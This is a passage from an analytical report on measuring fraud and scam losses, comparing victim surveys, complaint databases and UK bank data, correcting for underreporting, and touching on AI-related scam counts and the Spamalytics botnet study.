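Even with a perfect count of scam ads, an analyst would not know how many people paid or how much they lost. The most direct way to find out is to ask a random sample of the public, since victims know what they paid whether or not they reported it. Statistical agencies have measured burglary and assault this way for decades. Fraud losses are harder to survey, mainly because a small number of very large losses make up much of the total.

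### From answers to a national total

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) shows how the calculation works. In January and February 2026 the polling company asked 5,173 US adults, by web and mail, about scams during 2025. Its funders included Meta, JPMorganChase and AT&T. About 5.8% of respondents had personally lost money to a scam, and they lost $4,371 each on average. The national total is

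adults × share who were victims × mean loss = 267.2 million × 5.8% × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion.

Each respondent therefore represents about 51,700 adults, so each dollar of reported loss adds about $51,700 to the total. Roughly 300 respondents were victims, and the whole $68 billion estimate is scaled up from their combined losses of about $1.3 million.

Scaling up survey results to a whole population requires a sample that resembles it. Gallup recruits its panel mostly by dialling random phone numbers, then weights the answers to match the country by gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity and education. If adults without a degree are 60% of the population but 48% of respondents, each respondent without a degree counts 60/48 = 1.25 times. Weights can also correct a deliberate imbalance. The US Federal Trade Commission set minimum numbers of Black, Hispanic and American Indian respondents for its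 2017 fraud survey so that it had enough of each group to analyse, then weighted the results.

Weighting doesn't help if victims are more willing to respond than other people of the same age and education. In 2011 two Microsoft researchers, Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, showed that when victims are rare,

measured share ≈ true share × (victims' response rate / non-victims' response rate).

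If 20% of victims but only 10% of non-victims respond, the survey's estimate of the number of victims will be about twice the true number. A low response rate leaves more room for this error. The FTC survey reached 11–12% of the people it tried to interview. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs, had a provisional response rate of 48% in the year to March 2026. This was much lower than in the past, but the ONS found little effect on the reliability of its estimates.

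People also often report events that happened before the period a survey asks about, an error called *telescoping*. The main US crime survey interviews people repeatedly and uses earlier interviews to correct for this, but *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) acknowledges that the survey's fraud questions had no such correction. The recall period may also differ from the period a platform's records cover. The Crime Survey asks about the 12 months before each interview, so its results for the year to March 2025 cover crimes from April 2023 to February 2025.

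### What each survey counts as fraud

Who counts as a victim depends on the *screening questions*. Interviewers in the FTC survey described 21 kinds of experience and asked whether each had happened, without ever using the word "fraud". Anderson (2019) defends this approach in *Mass-Market Consumer Fraud in the United States* by citing the agency's first survey, in which many people who had experienced one of the listed frauds answered no when asked in general terms whether they had been victims of consumer fraud.

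The researchers counted respondents as victims of weight-loss fraud if they had bought a product that promised easy weight loss, used it, and lost less than half the weight they expected. This was the most common of the specific frauds, affecting 2.6% of adults. But the survey did not cover people who lost their savings to romance or investment scams.

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used a stricter definition, counting only cases in which the victim lost money to one of seven types of fraud. A buyer whose goods never arrived didn't count if the seller returned all the money without a claim or legal action. Morgan also reports results from the same interviews under four other definitions, with totals ranging from 1.9 million to 3.9 million victims.

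| Survey | Respondents | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, Anderson | 3,717 US adults, 2017 | 21 experiences, including unauthorised bills; no investment or romance fraud | 15.9% of adults in a year; median loss $100 |
| Bureau of Justice Statistics, Morgan | About 51,200 US adults, 2017 | Seven types of completed fraud | 1.25% of adults; $3.2 billion lost; mean $1,090, median $200 |
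| Crime Survey, ONS | People aged 16 and over in households in England and Wales, year to June 2026 | Deception and misuse of bank or card details, with or without a loss | 4.5 million incidents, up 11% in a year |
| Gallup | 5,173 US adults, early 2026 | Deception that led to a loss of money; no card fraud or identity theft unless someone tricked the victim | 5.8% of adults; $68 billion lost in 2025 |

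The two 2017 surveys covered much the same period in the same country, yet the FTC survey found almost 13 times the share of victims. The FTC's longer list of frauds explains part of the gap. But 4.0% of FTC respondents had paid for something that never arrived and had no satisfactory refund, while the Bureau found only 0.81% for all fraud involving products and services. Victims may have been more willing to take part in the FTC's survey. The Bureau asked its questions at the end of an interview about crime, which may also have led people to leave out minor incidents. A second wave of the Bureau's survey could have helped explain the difference, but the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Supplemental Fraud Survey (SFS)* page still lists 2017 as the latest data.

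Small changes in wording also matter. Gallup found that 24% of US adults had at some time been deceived into losing money. In another poll, about 3 in 10 said they had lost money *or personal information* to scams, according to Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026). The figure was 38% in a survey by AARP, an organisation for older Americans. That survey counted stolen money and the fraudulent use of sensitive information.

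The Crime Survey's headline number is the easiest to misuse in an estimate about a platform. Of its 4.5 million incidents, 2.8 million were bank and credit account fraud, which often involves stolen card details. In the detailed results for the year to March 2025, the ONS found that the offender and the victim had no contact in 79% of incidents. An analyst estimating how much fraud passes through a messaging app should therefore start from the other 21%. About 3 million of that year's 4.2 million incidents involved a loss, and of these losses, 70% were under £250 and 1% were £10,000 or more. Victims got all their money back in 2.1 million cases, so the choice between gross and net loss makes a large difference.

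### How a few answers decide the total

Florêncio and Herley argue that surveys of cybercrime losses depend on so few people that they can hardly be called surveys. If 5,000 respondents stand for 260 million adults, each represents 52,000. One false report of a $100,000 loss would then add $5.2 billion to the estimated national total. A victim who forgets a $2,000 loss would lower the estimate by $104 million, so it would take 50 such victims to cancel the one false report. Because nobody can report a loss below zero, wrong answers from people who lost nothing can only raise the estimate.

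In a 2006 FTC survey of identity theft, the researchers discarded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion to an estimate of $15.6 billion. One was a claim of $999,999 for "theft of intellectual property". The FTC's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion. Florêncio and Herley think it more likely that the estimates were extremely noisy than that identity theft really fell by two-thirds and then more than tripled. In a New York Times article that SiliconANGLE's *Good News on Security* (2012) quotes, they wrote that in some surveys one or two people's answers appeared to account for 90% of the estimate.

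Their best evidence for the direction of the error comes from surveys of sexual behaviour. Men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male partners, although the two averages must be equal in a closed population with as many men as women. A small number of men with very high answers produce most of the difference, which almost disappears among the 90% of people who report fewer than 20 partners. Fraud surveys have no second group to check the victims' answers against.

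People who wrongly say they were victims also distort a survey's estimate more when fraud is rare, just as a classifier's false flags do. If 0.5% of non-victims answered yes by mistake, they would make up about 8% of the people counted as victims in Gallup's survey but 40% of those in the Bureau's.

In a recent Gallup survey, the median loss per scam was $500 and the mean was $5,578, including scams against other members of the household. Florêncio and Herley use the ratio of mean to median to estimate how much of the total loss comes from the largest cases. They do this with a Pareto distribution, a curve that economists use to describe wealth. By that method, a mean 11 times the median implies that the largest 1% of scams account for about 80% of the money lost.

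That is probably too high. In a Pareto distribution with this mean and median, the middle half of losses would fall between about $340 and $970, whereas in the survey they fell between $125 and $2,000. A *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, comes much closer, with a range of $114 to $2,200. Under it, the costliest 1% of scams account for about 45% of the money lost, and the costliest 5% account for 71%. Gallup had 472 respondents with a scam in the household, so almost half the total would come from about five answers and most of it from 24. The argument from 2011 still applies, but less strongly.

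Florêncio and Herley go too far when they write that the bias is always upward. A victim too ashamed to mention a real loss of $100,000 lowers the total by $5.2 billion, as much as the false answer raises it. A survey can also miss the largest losses by chance. Suppose one adult in 100,000 loses $1 million in a year, or 2,600 people and $2.6 billion nationally. A survey of 5,000 has only about a 5% chance of including one of them. If it does, that person adds $52 billion to the estimate, and otherwise these losses add nothing. The average over many surveys would be correct, but each survey's estimate of these losses would be far from $2.6 billion.

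Gallup's 95% interval for the total, $33 billion to $114 billion, covers only part of this uncertainty. It comes from a *bootstrap*, a method that repeatedly draws new samples from the respondents' answers and records how much the result varies. These samples contain only losses that respondents reported, so the interval doesn't account for larger losses that the survey missed. It also doesn't account for false answers.

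### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to drop very large answers (*trimming*) or cap them (*winsorizing*). Capping answers at $50,000 would cut the effect of a $200,000 answer from $10.4 billion to $2.6 billion. But if the answer was true, the cap removes $7.8 billion of real losses from the estimate. The Bureau of Justice Statistics caps large answers to protect respondents' privacy, and Morgan notes that the true total is therefore likely to be higher than $3.2 billion. For investment scams, in which the largest losses are often genuine, a cap may remove much of what the analyst wants to measure. Publishing the total with and without the cap at least shows how much the cap changes it.

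Follow-up interviews can separate true answers from false ones. An interviewer could call back the 20 people with the largest losses, since so few answers matter, and ask for dates, payment methods and a bank statement. This costs little per survey, but it requires contact details, and Gallup thinks anonymity probably encouraged victims to speak. Checking only the large answers also creates a bias, because the interviewer will find a $5,000 loss recorded as $50,000 but miss a $50,000 loss recorded as $5,000. Interviewers should therefore also call a random sample of people who reported smaller losses or no fraud.

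Pooling several years of surveys makes the estimate more precise. If losses were stable, three years of surveys the size of Gallup's would narrow an interval $81 billion wide to about $47 billion, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. But a three-year average can't show whether losses rose after a new AI model came out or fell after a platform changed its rules. Tripling the sample in a single year avoids that problem but costs roughly three times as much.

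Medians are much steadier than means. For all scams in the household, Gallup's 95% interval was $350 to $500 for the median and $2,487 to $10,072 for the mean. The median works well for tracking the typical victim's loss from year to year, and *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Malek Ash, 2026) notes that more than half of the scams cost $500 or less. But the median can't replace the mean in a national total, since multiplying 15 million victims by $500 gives only $7.5 billion.

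Surveys of wealth use a better method, stratified sampling. The US Survey of Consumer Finances once added 438 households from two very wealthy groups, with median wealth of $50 million and $300 million, to 3,824 households drawn with equal probability. This is hard to do for fraud because nobody has a list of the people who lost the most. A bank could interview extra customers who made unusually large transfers, but it would miss losses paid in cash or through other institutions.

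### What victims know about the platform

Victims can often say where a scam began. In Gallup's survey, 17% of scams started with a purchase on a website, 15% with a phone call, 12% with a social media post and 10% with a text message. In the FTC's 2017 survey, which excluded several types of fraud from this question, victims first learned of the offer online in 54% of incidents, including 12% on social media. The ONS found that when victims had contact with the offender, that contact began by telephone in 39% of cases and online in 32%.

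Knowing how a scam started is not enough to estimate involved loss. Phone calls started 15% of the scams in the Gallup survey, were the main channel in 21%, and occurred at some point in 45%. An analyst who used the 15% figure would miss two-thirds of the scams that involved a call. The 45% figure is still a share of cases, so it doesn't measure how much money was lost.

Most surveys also ask about types of service rather than companies. Gallup gave respondents a single answer option for direct messages on social media or messaging apps, with WhatsApp and Discord as examples. Victims can often be more specific. In follow-up interviews, one man described moving from Facebook Marketplace to Facebook Messenger and then to an outside website. A woman who answered a job ad on LinkedIn said the conversation moved to email, text messages and Microsoft Teams. Gallup did not verify these stories,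 but a platform could compare such details with its own records.

Sample size also limits these estimates. The 12% of scams that began with a social media post amount to about 57 cases, and any one network would have fewer. That is enough to roughly estimate the share of cases on each of the largest networks, but a dollar figure for one of them might depend on two or three answers.

AI is much harder for victims to identify. When asked "Did the scam include any of the following?", 12% said that theirs had included AI or a deepfake. All of these scams had cost someone money. Sampling error alone would allow roughly 9% to 15%, but the larger problem is that, as Gallup warns, victims may not have been able to tell. A victim may recognise a deepfake of a celebrity after learning that the celebrity never made the video. A written message seldom contains a similar clue that AI wrote it, and is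 even less likely to show which model did.

Some victims may also have answered yes when the fraudsters used no AI. A Morocoin investor, for example, could reasonably have said the scam included AI because of its fake AI "signals".

The correction for a judge's mistakes shows that the 12% is consistent with very different true shares. If victims recognised 30% of the scams that used AI, and 5% of the other victims said yes by mistake, the true share would be 28%. If they recognised 60% and 10% said yes by mistake, it would be 4%. Without a measurement of these error rates, the survey gives only the share of victims who *noticed or suspected* AI. Neither that share nor the true one is an estimate of added loss.

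### Better questions

Some of these problems come from the wording, and a survey could fix them at little cost.

| What the analyst needs | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Money lost | "How much of your own money did you send in total, including any fees? Leave out profits that a website or app showed you." |
| First contact | "Which website, app or phone service were you using when you first saw or heard from them?" |
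| All platforms involved | "Which of these services did you or they use at any point before the last payment?" (with a list of names) |
| Signs of AI | "Did you see a video or hear a voice that turned out to be fake? How did you find out?" |

The first question would keep fictitious trading profits, like those on the Morocoin site, out of the reported loss. Surveys should ask it about every scam in the period. Gallup asked each household only about its costliest scam, which keeps the interview short but omits losses from any others. The questions about platforms need a "don't know" option, because people who must choose may name the most famous app.

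Survey questions about the use of AI in a fraud should cover things the victim could observe. Asking how the victim found out that AI was used lets the analyst separate a bank's confirmation from a guess. Researchers could also give half the respondents the usual question about "AI or a deepfake" and the other half a more concrete question about what they observed. If the shares reporting AI differed widely between the two groups, the wording would explain much of the result.

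Asking victims for the evidence they kept would be even more useful. Many have the messages, the account name, a screenshot of the ad or the address of the wallet they paid. With the victim's consent, a messaging app could look up the account, and an AI developer could search its logs for the same text. A match could identify the model even if the victim didn't know one was involved. Finding no match would prove little, because the fraudster might have edited the text or used another company's model.

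## Complaints and bank reports, corrected for victims who do not report

Gallup's survey found roughly 300 victims. Complaint databases and bank records cover hundreds of thousands, including many of the very large losses that a survey of 5,000 people would usually miss, but they contain only reported frauds. To estimate total losses from reported losses, an analyst needs the *reporting rate*, the share of victims or of losses that reaches a given database. One divided by this rate is the *underreporting multiplier*.

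### The main databases

The FTC's Consumer Sentinel draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, companies and consumer groups (The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*). Reported losses in 2025 totaled $15.9 billion across about 3 million fraud reports, up from 2.6 million reports in 2024 (Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026)).

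The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) covers online crime in general, including ransomware, data breaches and harassment as well as fraud. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, with losses up 26% from the year before. The category the FBI calls "cyber-enabled fraud" accounts for 452,868 of the complaints and $17.7 billion of the losses. Companies complain to IC3 as well as individuals, and $3.0 billion of the total losses comes from business email compromise, in which criminals use a hacked or imitated email account to get an organisation to pay them.

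The best UK figures come from banks. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the industry's trade body, puts the money stolen in 2025 at £1.28 billion. Of this, £576.4 million was *authorised push payment* (APP) fraud, in which the fraudster tricks the victim into sending the money. The rest was unauthorised, mostly card fraud. APP fraud is closer to what ad networks and messaging apps enable, because it requires deceiving someone. These figures do not subtract refunds. Victims of APP fraud got back £354.3 million, so their net loss was £222.1 million.

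Such totals can change after publication. The Payments Association (2026) gives the UK's APP loss for 2024 as £450.7 million, while UK Finance's latest edition gives £484.0 million. An analyst who compared the new 2025 figure with the old 2024 figure would find a 28% rise instead of a 19% rise.

### How one loss can enter twice

UK Finance counts accounts, not people, so a victim who pays a fraudster from two accounts becomes two cases. Its 248,070 authorised push payment (APP) cases in 2025 included 519,433 payments. If a victim moves £10,000 from one bank to their own account at another and then sends it to a fake trading site, both banks could record a £10,000 fraud. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator acknowledges in its *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) that banks disagree over which payments in such chains count as scams.

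In the United States, one victim may complain to the FTC, the FBI and a Better Business Bureau (BBB), a private non-profit that takes complaints about companies. A relative may file another report. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) found that someone else filed about 16% of the 2024 reports about people aged 80 and over.

Sentinel also receives part of IC3's data, so adding the FTC and FBI totals would count some losses twice. The size of the overlap is unknown, so the combined total for 2025 lies somewhere between $20.9 billion, if IC3 had every loss in Sentinel, and $36.8 billion, the sum of the two totals, if there were no overlap.

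IC3 gives each complaint a crime type, such as investment fraud, and may add a *descriptor*, such as "cryptocurrency" or "AI related". A similar mistake is to add the losses under a descriptor to the total, which already includes them. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), a press release from the Consumer Federation of America, a US consumer group, makes this mistake when it says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion".

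### Asking victims whether they complained

The simplest way to find the reporting rate is to ask victims in a fraud survey whether they complained, and to whom. Anderson's *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021) uses the FTC's surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45% of cases, the victim had complained to someone other than family and friends, most often the seller or manufacturer (30%). The victim had told a bank, card company or other payment service in about 12% of cases, and a government body or Better Business Bureau in only 4.8%.

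A reporting rate of 4.8% implies a multiplier of about 21, but the rate varied greatly with the type of fraud. Around 20% of debt-relief victims complained to one of these bodies, compared with less than 1% of buyers of fraudulent weight-loss products. The multiplier would be about 5 for the first group and more than 100 for the second. Most of the losses were small, and the 2017 survey left out investment and romance scams, so the 4.8% is weak evidence of how often people report losing their savings.

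The complaints in the 4.8% also do not all reach the same database. About 1.5% of victims went to the local police or a local consumer agency, which may not pass the case on to Sentinel or IC3.

### Comparing complaints with customer lists

A survey depends on victims remembering whether they complained. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) avoids this by using nine law enforcement cases in which the FTC had the company's customer records. It counts victims from those records and complaints about the same company from Sentinel.

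| Case | Victims | Complaints | Complaints as share of victims | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B (name withheld) | 12,311,307 | 4,271 | 0.035% | $40–90 |
| Ideal (payday loan applications) | 2,010,169 | 1,403 | 0.070% | $30–40 |
| SimplePure (dietary supplements) | 681,124 | 650 | 0.095% | $90 |
| WinFixer (computer security) | 304,493 | 1,062 | 0.35% | $60 |
| Platinum (payday loan applications) | 69,576 | 510 | 0.73% | $110 |
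| PHLG (money transfers for imposter scams) | 2,641 | 289 | 10.9% | $500 |
| AdvStrategy (business opportunity) | 11,361 | 322 | 2.8% | $2,200 |
| Guidance (business coaching) | 6,696 | 193 | 2.9% | $1,600–8,000 |
| MoneyNow (business opportunity) | 1,801 | 259 | 14.4% | $2,800 |

From this research the FTC takes average reporting rates of 2.0% for cases with average losses under $1,000 and 6.7% for cases with higher average losses. Both numbers match the simple averages of the rates in the table, so a case with 2,641 victims counts as much as one with 12 million. This equal weighting greatly affects the 2.0%, which comes almost entirely from PHLG. The other five small-loss cases average 0.26%. Pooling the victims in all six cases gives a rate of 0.05%.

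Raval's way of choosing cases probably raised the complaint rates too. He included only cases with at least 150 complaints, because he needed that many to study who complains. A fraud as small as MoneyNow could enter the study only if at least 8% of its victims had complained, and the two smallest cases do have the highest rates. The authorities also use complaints to decide whom to investigate, so a fraud that nobody reports is less likely to become a case. Both effects would make the multiplier too small.

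Raval's main finding was that reporting differs between communities. Complaints per victim fall by 61% as the share of black residents in a postal area rises from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents. To correct for this, he calculated that complaints from majority-black areas should count about twice as much as those from a typical area. If one of two platforms has more users from communities that seldom complain, applying a single national multiplier to both will understate that platform's share of the losses.

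### The FTC's range for 2024

The FTC used the two rates to estimate total US fraud losses in 2024. It grouped the losses reported to Sentinel by size and scaled up each group under two assumptions.

| Loss per victim | Reported | Rate (high estimate) | Total (high estimate) | Rate (low estimate) | Total (low estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | 2.0% | $7.7 billion | 2.0% | $7.7 billion |
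| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | 6.7% | $11.8 billion | 6.7% | $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | 6.7% | $176 billion | 100% | $11.8 billion |
| All losses | $12.7 billion | | $196 billion | | $31.3 billion |

The first two rows are the same in both estimates, so the gap of about $165 billion comes from the reporting rate for losses of $10,000 or more, which nobody has measured. None of Raval's nine cases had an average loss that large. Only 13% of the people who reported a loss had lost $10,000 or more, but they accounted for 93% of the money.

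If *r* is the share of these large losses that victims report, the FTC's calculation becomes

total = $19.5 billion + $11.8 billion / *r*.

A rate of 50% gives $43 billion, 25% gives $67 billion and 10% gives $138 billion. The rate could be high because someone who has lost a house deposit has more reason to contact the authorities than someone who has lost $40, and in Raval's cases people with larger losses generally complained more often. But it could also be low, because large losses can bring more shame and victims of long investment scams may not realise for months that they have been defrauded.

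The FTC calls its low estimate "very conservative", since some people who lose $10,000 surely tell no one. The high estimate isn't an upper limit, because *r* could be below 6.7%. If *r* were 3%, the total would be about $413 billion. The other reporting rates are also uncertain. Leaving out PHLG lowers the rate for losses under $1,000 to 0.26%, which would raise the estimate of those losses from $7.7 billion to about $60 billion.

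In PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*, FTC official Lois Greisman attributes most of the rise in reported losses to a sharp increase in reports of $100,000 or more. Estimates of the trend in fraud therefore depend more each year on how often victims report large losses, which nobody has measured.

Raval's method could supply the reporting rate for large losses. When investigators obtain the customer database of a fake trading site, they can look up its victims in Sentinel and IC3. If the database listed 1,000 people who had each lost at least $10,000, and 250 had reported it, the rate would be 25%, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 28%. In the FTC's formula, this would narrow the range from $31–196 billion to about $62–72 billion. One site's victims might not be typical, so the estimate would need several such databases, preferably from frauds discovered by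 means other than complaints. The calculation should also use the share of the money reported, in case victims who lost $500,000 report at a different rate from those who lost $15,000.

### One multiplier for everything

The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) uses a simpler method. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' 2017 survey, about 14% of fraud victims, or about one in 7.1, had reported the crime to the police. The report therefore multiplies IC3's $20.9 billion by 7.1 to estimate losses of $148.2 billion for 2025.

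However, the 14% is a share of victims, and the group applies it to money. Suppose 900 people lose $100 each and 5% of them report it, while 100 people lose $50,000 each and 40% report it. Then 85 of the 1,000 victims report, or 8.5%, so the multiplier is about 12. Their reported losses are about $2 million, which gives an estimated total of $23.6 million, but the true total is $5.1 million. When people with large losses report more often than others, a multiplier based on victims makes the total too high.

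Another mismatch would instead call for a larger multiplier. Those 14% told some police force, but many of them will never have filed a complaint with IC3, so IC3's data probably includes less than 14% of victims. The survey also covered only fraud against individuals, but the group applies its result to company losses, ransomware and data breaches. Business email compromise contributes $21.6 billion to the estimate.

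The Consumer Federation calls its multiplier of 7.1 conservative, because some studies find that only 4–5% of victims report, which implies multipliers of 20 to 25. Those would put the total between $418 billion and $522 billion. The $148 billion estimate could be too high or too low, because its errors push in different directions and nobody has measured their size.

A fixed multiplier also does not change the percentage growth from year to year. The group reports that losses rose 25.8% in a year, which is the rise in IC3's own figures.

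### More complaints without more fraud

A trend in complaints can be misleading even when the database stays the same. In October 2020 the FTC replaced its online complaint form, which had seven steps and began by telling people that the agency could not resolve individual complaints. The new form had two steps and the slogan "Report to help fight fraud!"

Grosz and Raval (2024), in *Amplifying Consumers' Voice*, compared complaints just before and after the change. Completed online complaints rose by 28%, but the number of people arriving at the site and the number of Google searches leading to it didn't change. Complaints to the FTC by phone and to other organisations did not rise similarly. The whole increase came from people who would previously have given up partway through the form.

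A fixed multiplier would have mistaken the extra complaints after the redesign for extra fraud. If 5% of victims had been completing the form before the redesign, the multiplier would have been 20, and 1,000 complaints would have represented 20,000 victims. After the redesign, 20,000 victims would have filed 1,280 complaints, and the old multiplier would have given an estimate of 25,600 victims.

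The mix of complaints changed too. The largest increases were in reports of telemarketing and imposter scams, which reach many people but take money from few of them. An analyst comparing types of fraud before and after that date would have seen a shift caused at least partly by the form.

UK bank data may have a similar break in October 2024, when banks had to start reimbursing most victims of APP fraud. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, victims got back 60% of the money lost before the change and 88% of the losses covered by the new rules in their first year. Victims have more reason to tell their bank when a refund is more likely, so some of the 7% rise in APP cases in 2025 may come from a larger share of victims reporting, although UK Finance's figures can't show how much.

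### UK losses by platform

UK banks also ask victims where the fraud began. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Unmasking how fraudsters target UK consumers in the digital age* (2024) used the answers to produce a rare national breakdown of losses by named platform. It covers £341 million of losses from 2023 cases at the 14 largest banking groups.

| Where the victim said it began | Share of cases | Share of money | Average loss per case |
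|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's platforms | 54% | 18% | £525 |
| Phone calls and text messages | 12% | 31% | £3,975 |
| Email | 2% | 10% | £8,850 |
| Unknown | 9% | 16% | £2,856 |

Meta's share is three times as large by cases as by money because so many of its cases are purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive. Purchase scams made up 68% of all APP cases but 21% of the losses. Fraudsters who pose as bank staff or police officers mostly use the phone and try to empty the victim's account.

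These percentages, like the survey answers about where a scam began, aren't shares of involved loss. The regulator asked for the service on which the fraudster made contact or the victim saw an ad or profile, and banks assign each case to a single origin. A WhatsApp group that followed a Facebook ad may therefore be missing from the record.

The regulator warns that victims may not remember where a scam started, or may name the wrong service. A person who met a fraudster on a dating site and later spoke to him by phone might tell the bank that the scam started with a call. Bank staff can also record the answer incorrectly. In impersonation scams, a company may appear as the origin because the fraudster used its name.

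The cases of unknown origin alone leave Meta's share of the losses anywhere from 18%, if none of them began on its platforms, to 35%, if all of them did. Dividing the money lost in these cases in the same proportions as the rest gives 22%, but frauds whose origin the victim can't identify may well differ from the others.

The shares also depend on how WhatsApp is classified. The regulator treats it as social media, while the banking industry counts it as telecommunications. WhatsApp accounted for about 5% of the money, so the industry's definition would lower the social media and messaging share from 20% to about 15% and raise the telecommunications share from 31% to about 37%.

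The regulator said in 2024 that it intended to publish this breakdown every year, but its February 2026 report on APP scams has no figures by platform, only a plan to consult on scam data. UK Finance still publishes shares by sector, but the unknown category has grown.

| Share of APP losses | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 36% | 30% | 29% | 32% |
| Telecommunications | 45% | 43% | 36% | 28% |
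| Email | 12% | 11% | 10% | 7% |
| Other | 3% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Unable to ascertain | 4% | 11% | 18% | 24% |

We can't tell from the table whether the online share of losses rose or fell between 2022 and 2025, because the origin of some losses is unknown. Losses known to have originated online fell from 36% to 32% of all losses, but rose from about 38% to 42% of losses with a known origin. Depending on how many of the unknown losses originated online, the true share was between 36% and 40% in 2022 and between 32% and 56% in 2025.

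### IC3's first count of AI

IC3 first published a count of AI-related complaints in its 2025 report, which lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. They accounted for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses.

Complaints with the AI label involved an average loss of about $39,900, almost twice the average for all complaints. The type of fraud could explain the whole difference, so these averages don't show that AI makes a scam twice as profitable. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, $632 million of the AI losses came from investment scams. The average investment complaint of any kind involved a loss of about $118,500.

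In Gallup's survey, 12% of scams involved AI or a deepfake, according to the victims. Part of the gap between Gallup's figure and IC3's arises because Gallup's percentage covers only scams that cost someone money, while IC3's total includes harassment, data breaches and attempted frauds. But even if every AI-labeled complaint to IC3 were about fraud, those complaints would account for only 4.9% of fraud complaints and 5.0% of fraud losses.

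Differences in how the information was collected probably explain much of the rest. Gallup put the question to everyone who described a scam. iTnews describes the FBI's count as complaints that "referenced AI", and someone reporting stolen savings may not think to mention how the messages were written.

iTnews also reports the bureau's warning that its figure may be too low. That is likely, but $893 million isn't a guaranteed minimum, because fake "AI signals" like Morocoin's can lead victims to mention AI that the fraudsters never used.

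The Consumer Federation multiplies the $893 million by 7.1 to get its estimate of $6.3 billion. This attempts to correct for victims who didn't complain, but not for those who complained without knowing that AI was involved. A full correction needs both rates:

AI-involved loss = reported AI loss / (reporting rate × recognition rate).

If victims report 50% of the money and recognise AI in 60% of the cases where fraudsters used it, the result is about $3 billion. If the rates are 25% and 30%, it is about $12 billion. Both figures estimate involved loss, not added loss, and assume that nobody mentions AI by mistake.

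Next year's count could be higher even if fraudsters do nothing differently. People may mention AI more often as they hear more about it, or IC3 may get better at applying the label.

### National totals side by side

| Source | Year | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Justice Statistics survey | 2017 | Seven types of completed fraud against US adults | $3.2 billion |
| FTC, reported | 2024 | Fraud reports in Sentinel, including some from IC3 | $12.7 billion |
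| FTC, corrected | 2024 | The same reports, scaled up for underreporting | $31.3–195.9 billion |
| FTC, reported | 2025 | Fraud reports in Sentinel | $15.9 billion |
| FBI, fraud only | 2025 | Cyber-enabled fraud against people and companies | $17.7 billion |
| FBI, all complaints | 2025 | All internet crime reported to IC3 | $20.9 billion |
| Gallup survey | 2025 | Scams in which US adults personally lost money | $68 billion (95% interval $33–114 billion) |
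| Consumer Federation of America | 2025 | IC3's total multiplied by 7.1 | $148.2 billion |
| Payment Systems Regulator | 2023 | APP fraud at 14 UK banking groups | £341 million |
| UK Finance | 2023 | APP fraud at a wider set of UK firms | £459.7 million |
| UK Finance | 2025 | APP fraud | £576.4 million |
| UK Finance | 2025 | APP and unauthorised fraud | £1.28 billion |

The US totals for 2025 alone range from $15.9 billion to $148.2 billion. Gallup's $68 billion is 21 times the $3.2 billion from 2017, but the two surveys used different questions and definitions, so the ratio does not reliably measure growth in fraud. The UK totals look small next to the American ones partly because they include only payments that banks recorded as fraud, with no correction for victims who did not report.

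Dividing a reported total by a survey total for the same year gives another estimate of the reporting rate, this time as a share of money. This works only if both sources count the same thing. UK Finance recorded 4.06 million cases of fraud with a loss in 2025, while the Crime Survey for England and Wales found about 3 million such incidents in the year to March 2025. Those figures would give an impossible reporting rate of about 135%. Much of the excess may arise because the bank figures count each card or account separately and include businesses.

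The American sources agree more closely. Sentinel's $15.9 billion is 23% of Gallup's $68 billion, or between 14% and 48% across Gallup's interval. The FTC's high estimate for 2024 implies that victims reported 6.5% of the money lost, and its low estimate implies about 41%. Gallup's result therefore supports the lower part of the FTC's range for total losses, unless its sample missed most of the money lost in the largest frauds.

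## Following cases from first contact to payment

Neither victims' reports nor platform audits reveal the conversion rate. Observing it requires following the same cases from first contact to payment. Researchers have done this for spam by taking over part of a criminal network. Others have traced crypto payments, which covers the later part of the path. Banks and platforms could cover the whole path by matching their records, but the programs they have set up so far serve a different purpose.

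### Measuring spam sales from inside a botnet

In early 2008 a botnet called Storm, a network of hijacked computers that criminals controlled remotely, was advertising an online pharmacy by email. Storm's computers got their instructions through other hijacked machines, which relayed the text of each message and the addresses to send it to. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) ran eight of these relays and replaced the pharmacy links in passing instructions with links to a copy of the site they had built. Recipients got no more spam than they would have otherwise, but anyone who clicked arrived at the researchers' site, and a code in each link identified the email.

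The copy let visitors fill a shopping cart but showed an error when they tried to check out, because taking payment details would have raised legal and ethical problems. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

| Stage | Number | Sales per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 1 in 12.4 million |
| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million | 1 in 3 million |
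| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 1 in 376 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | |

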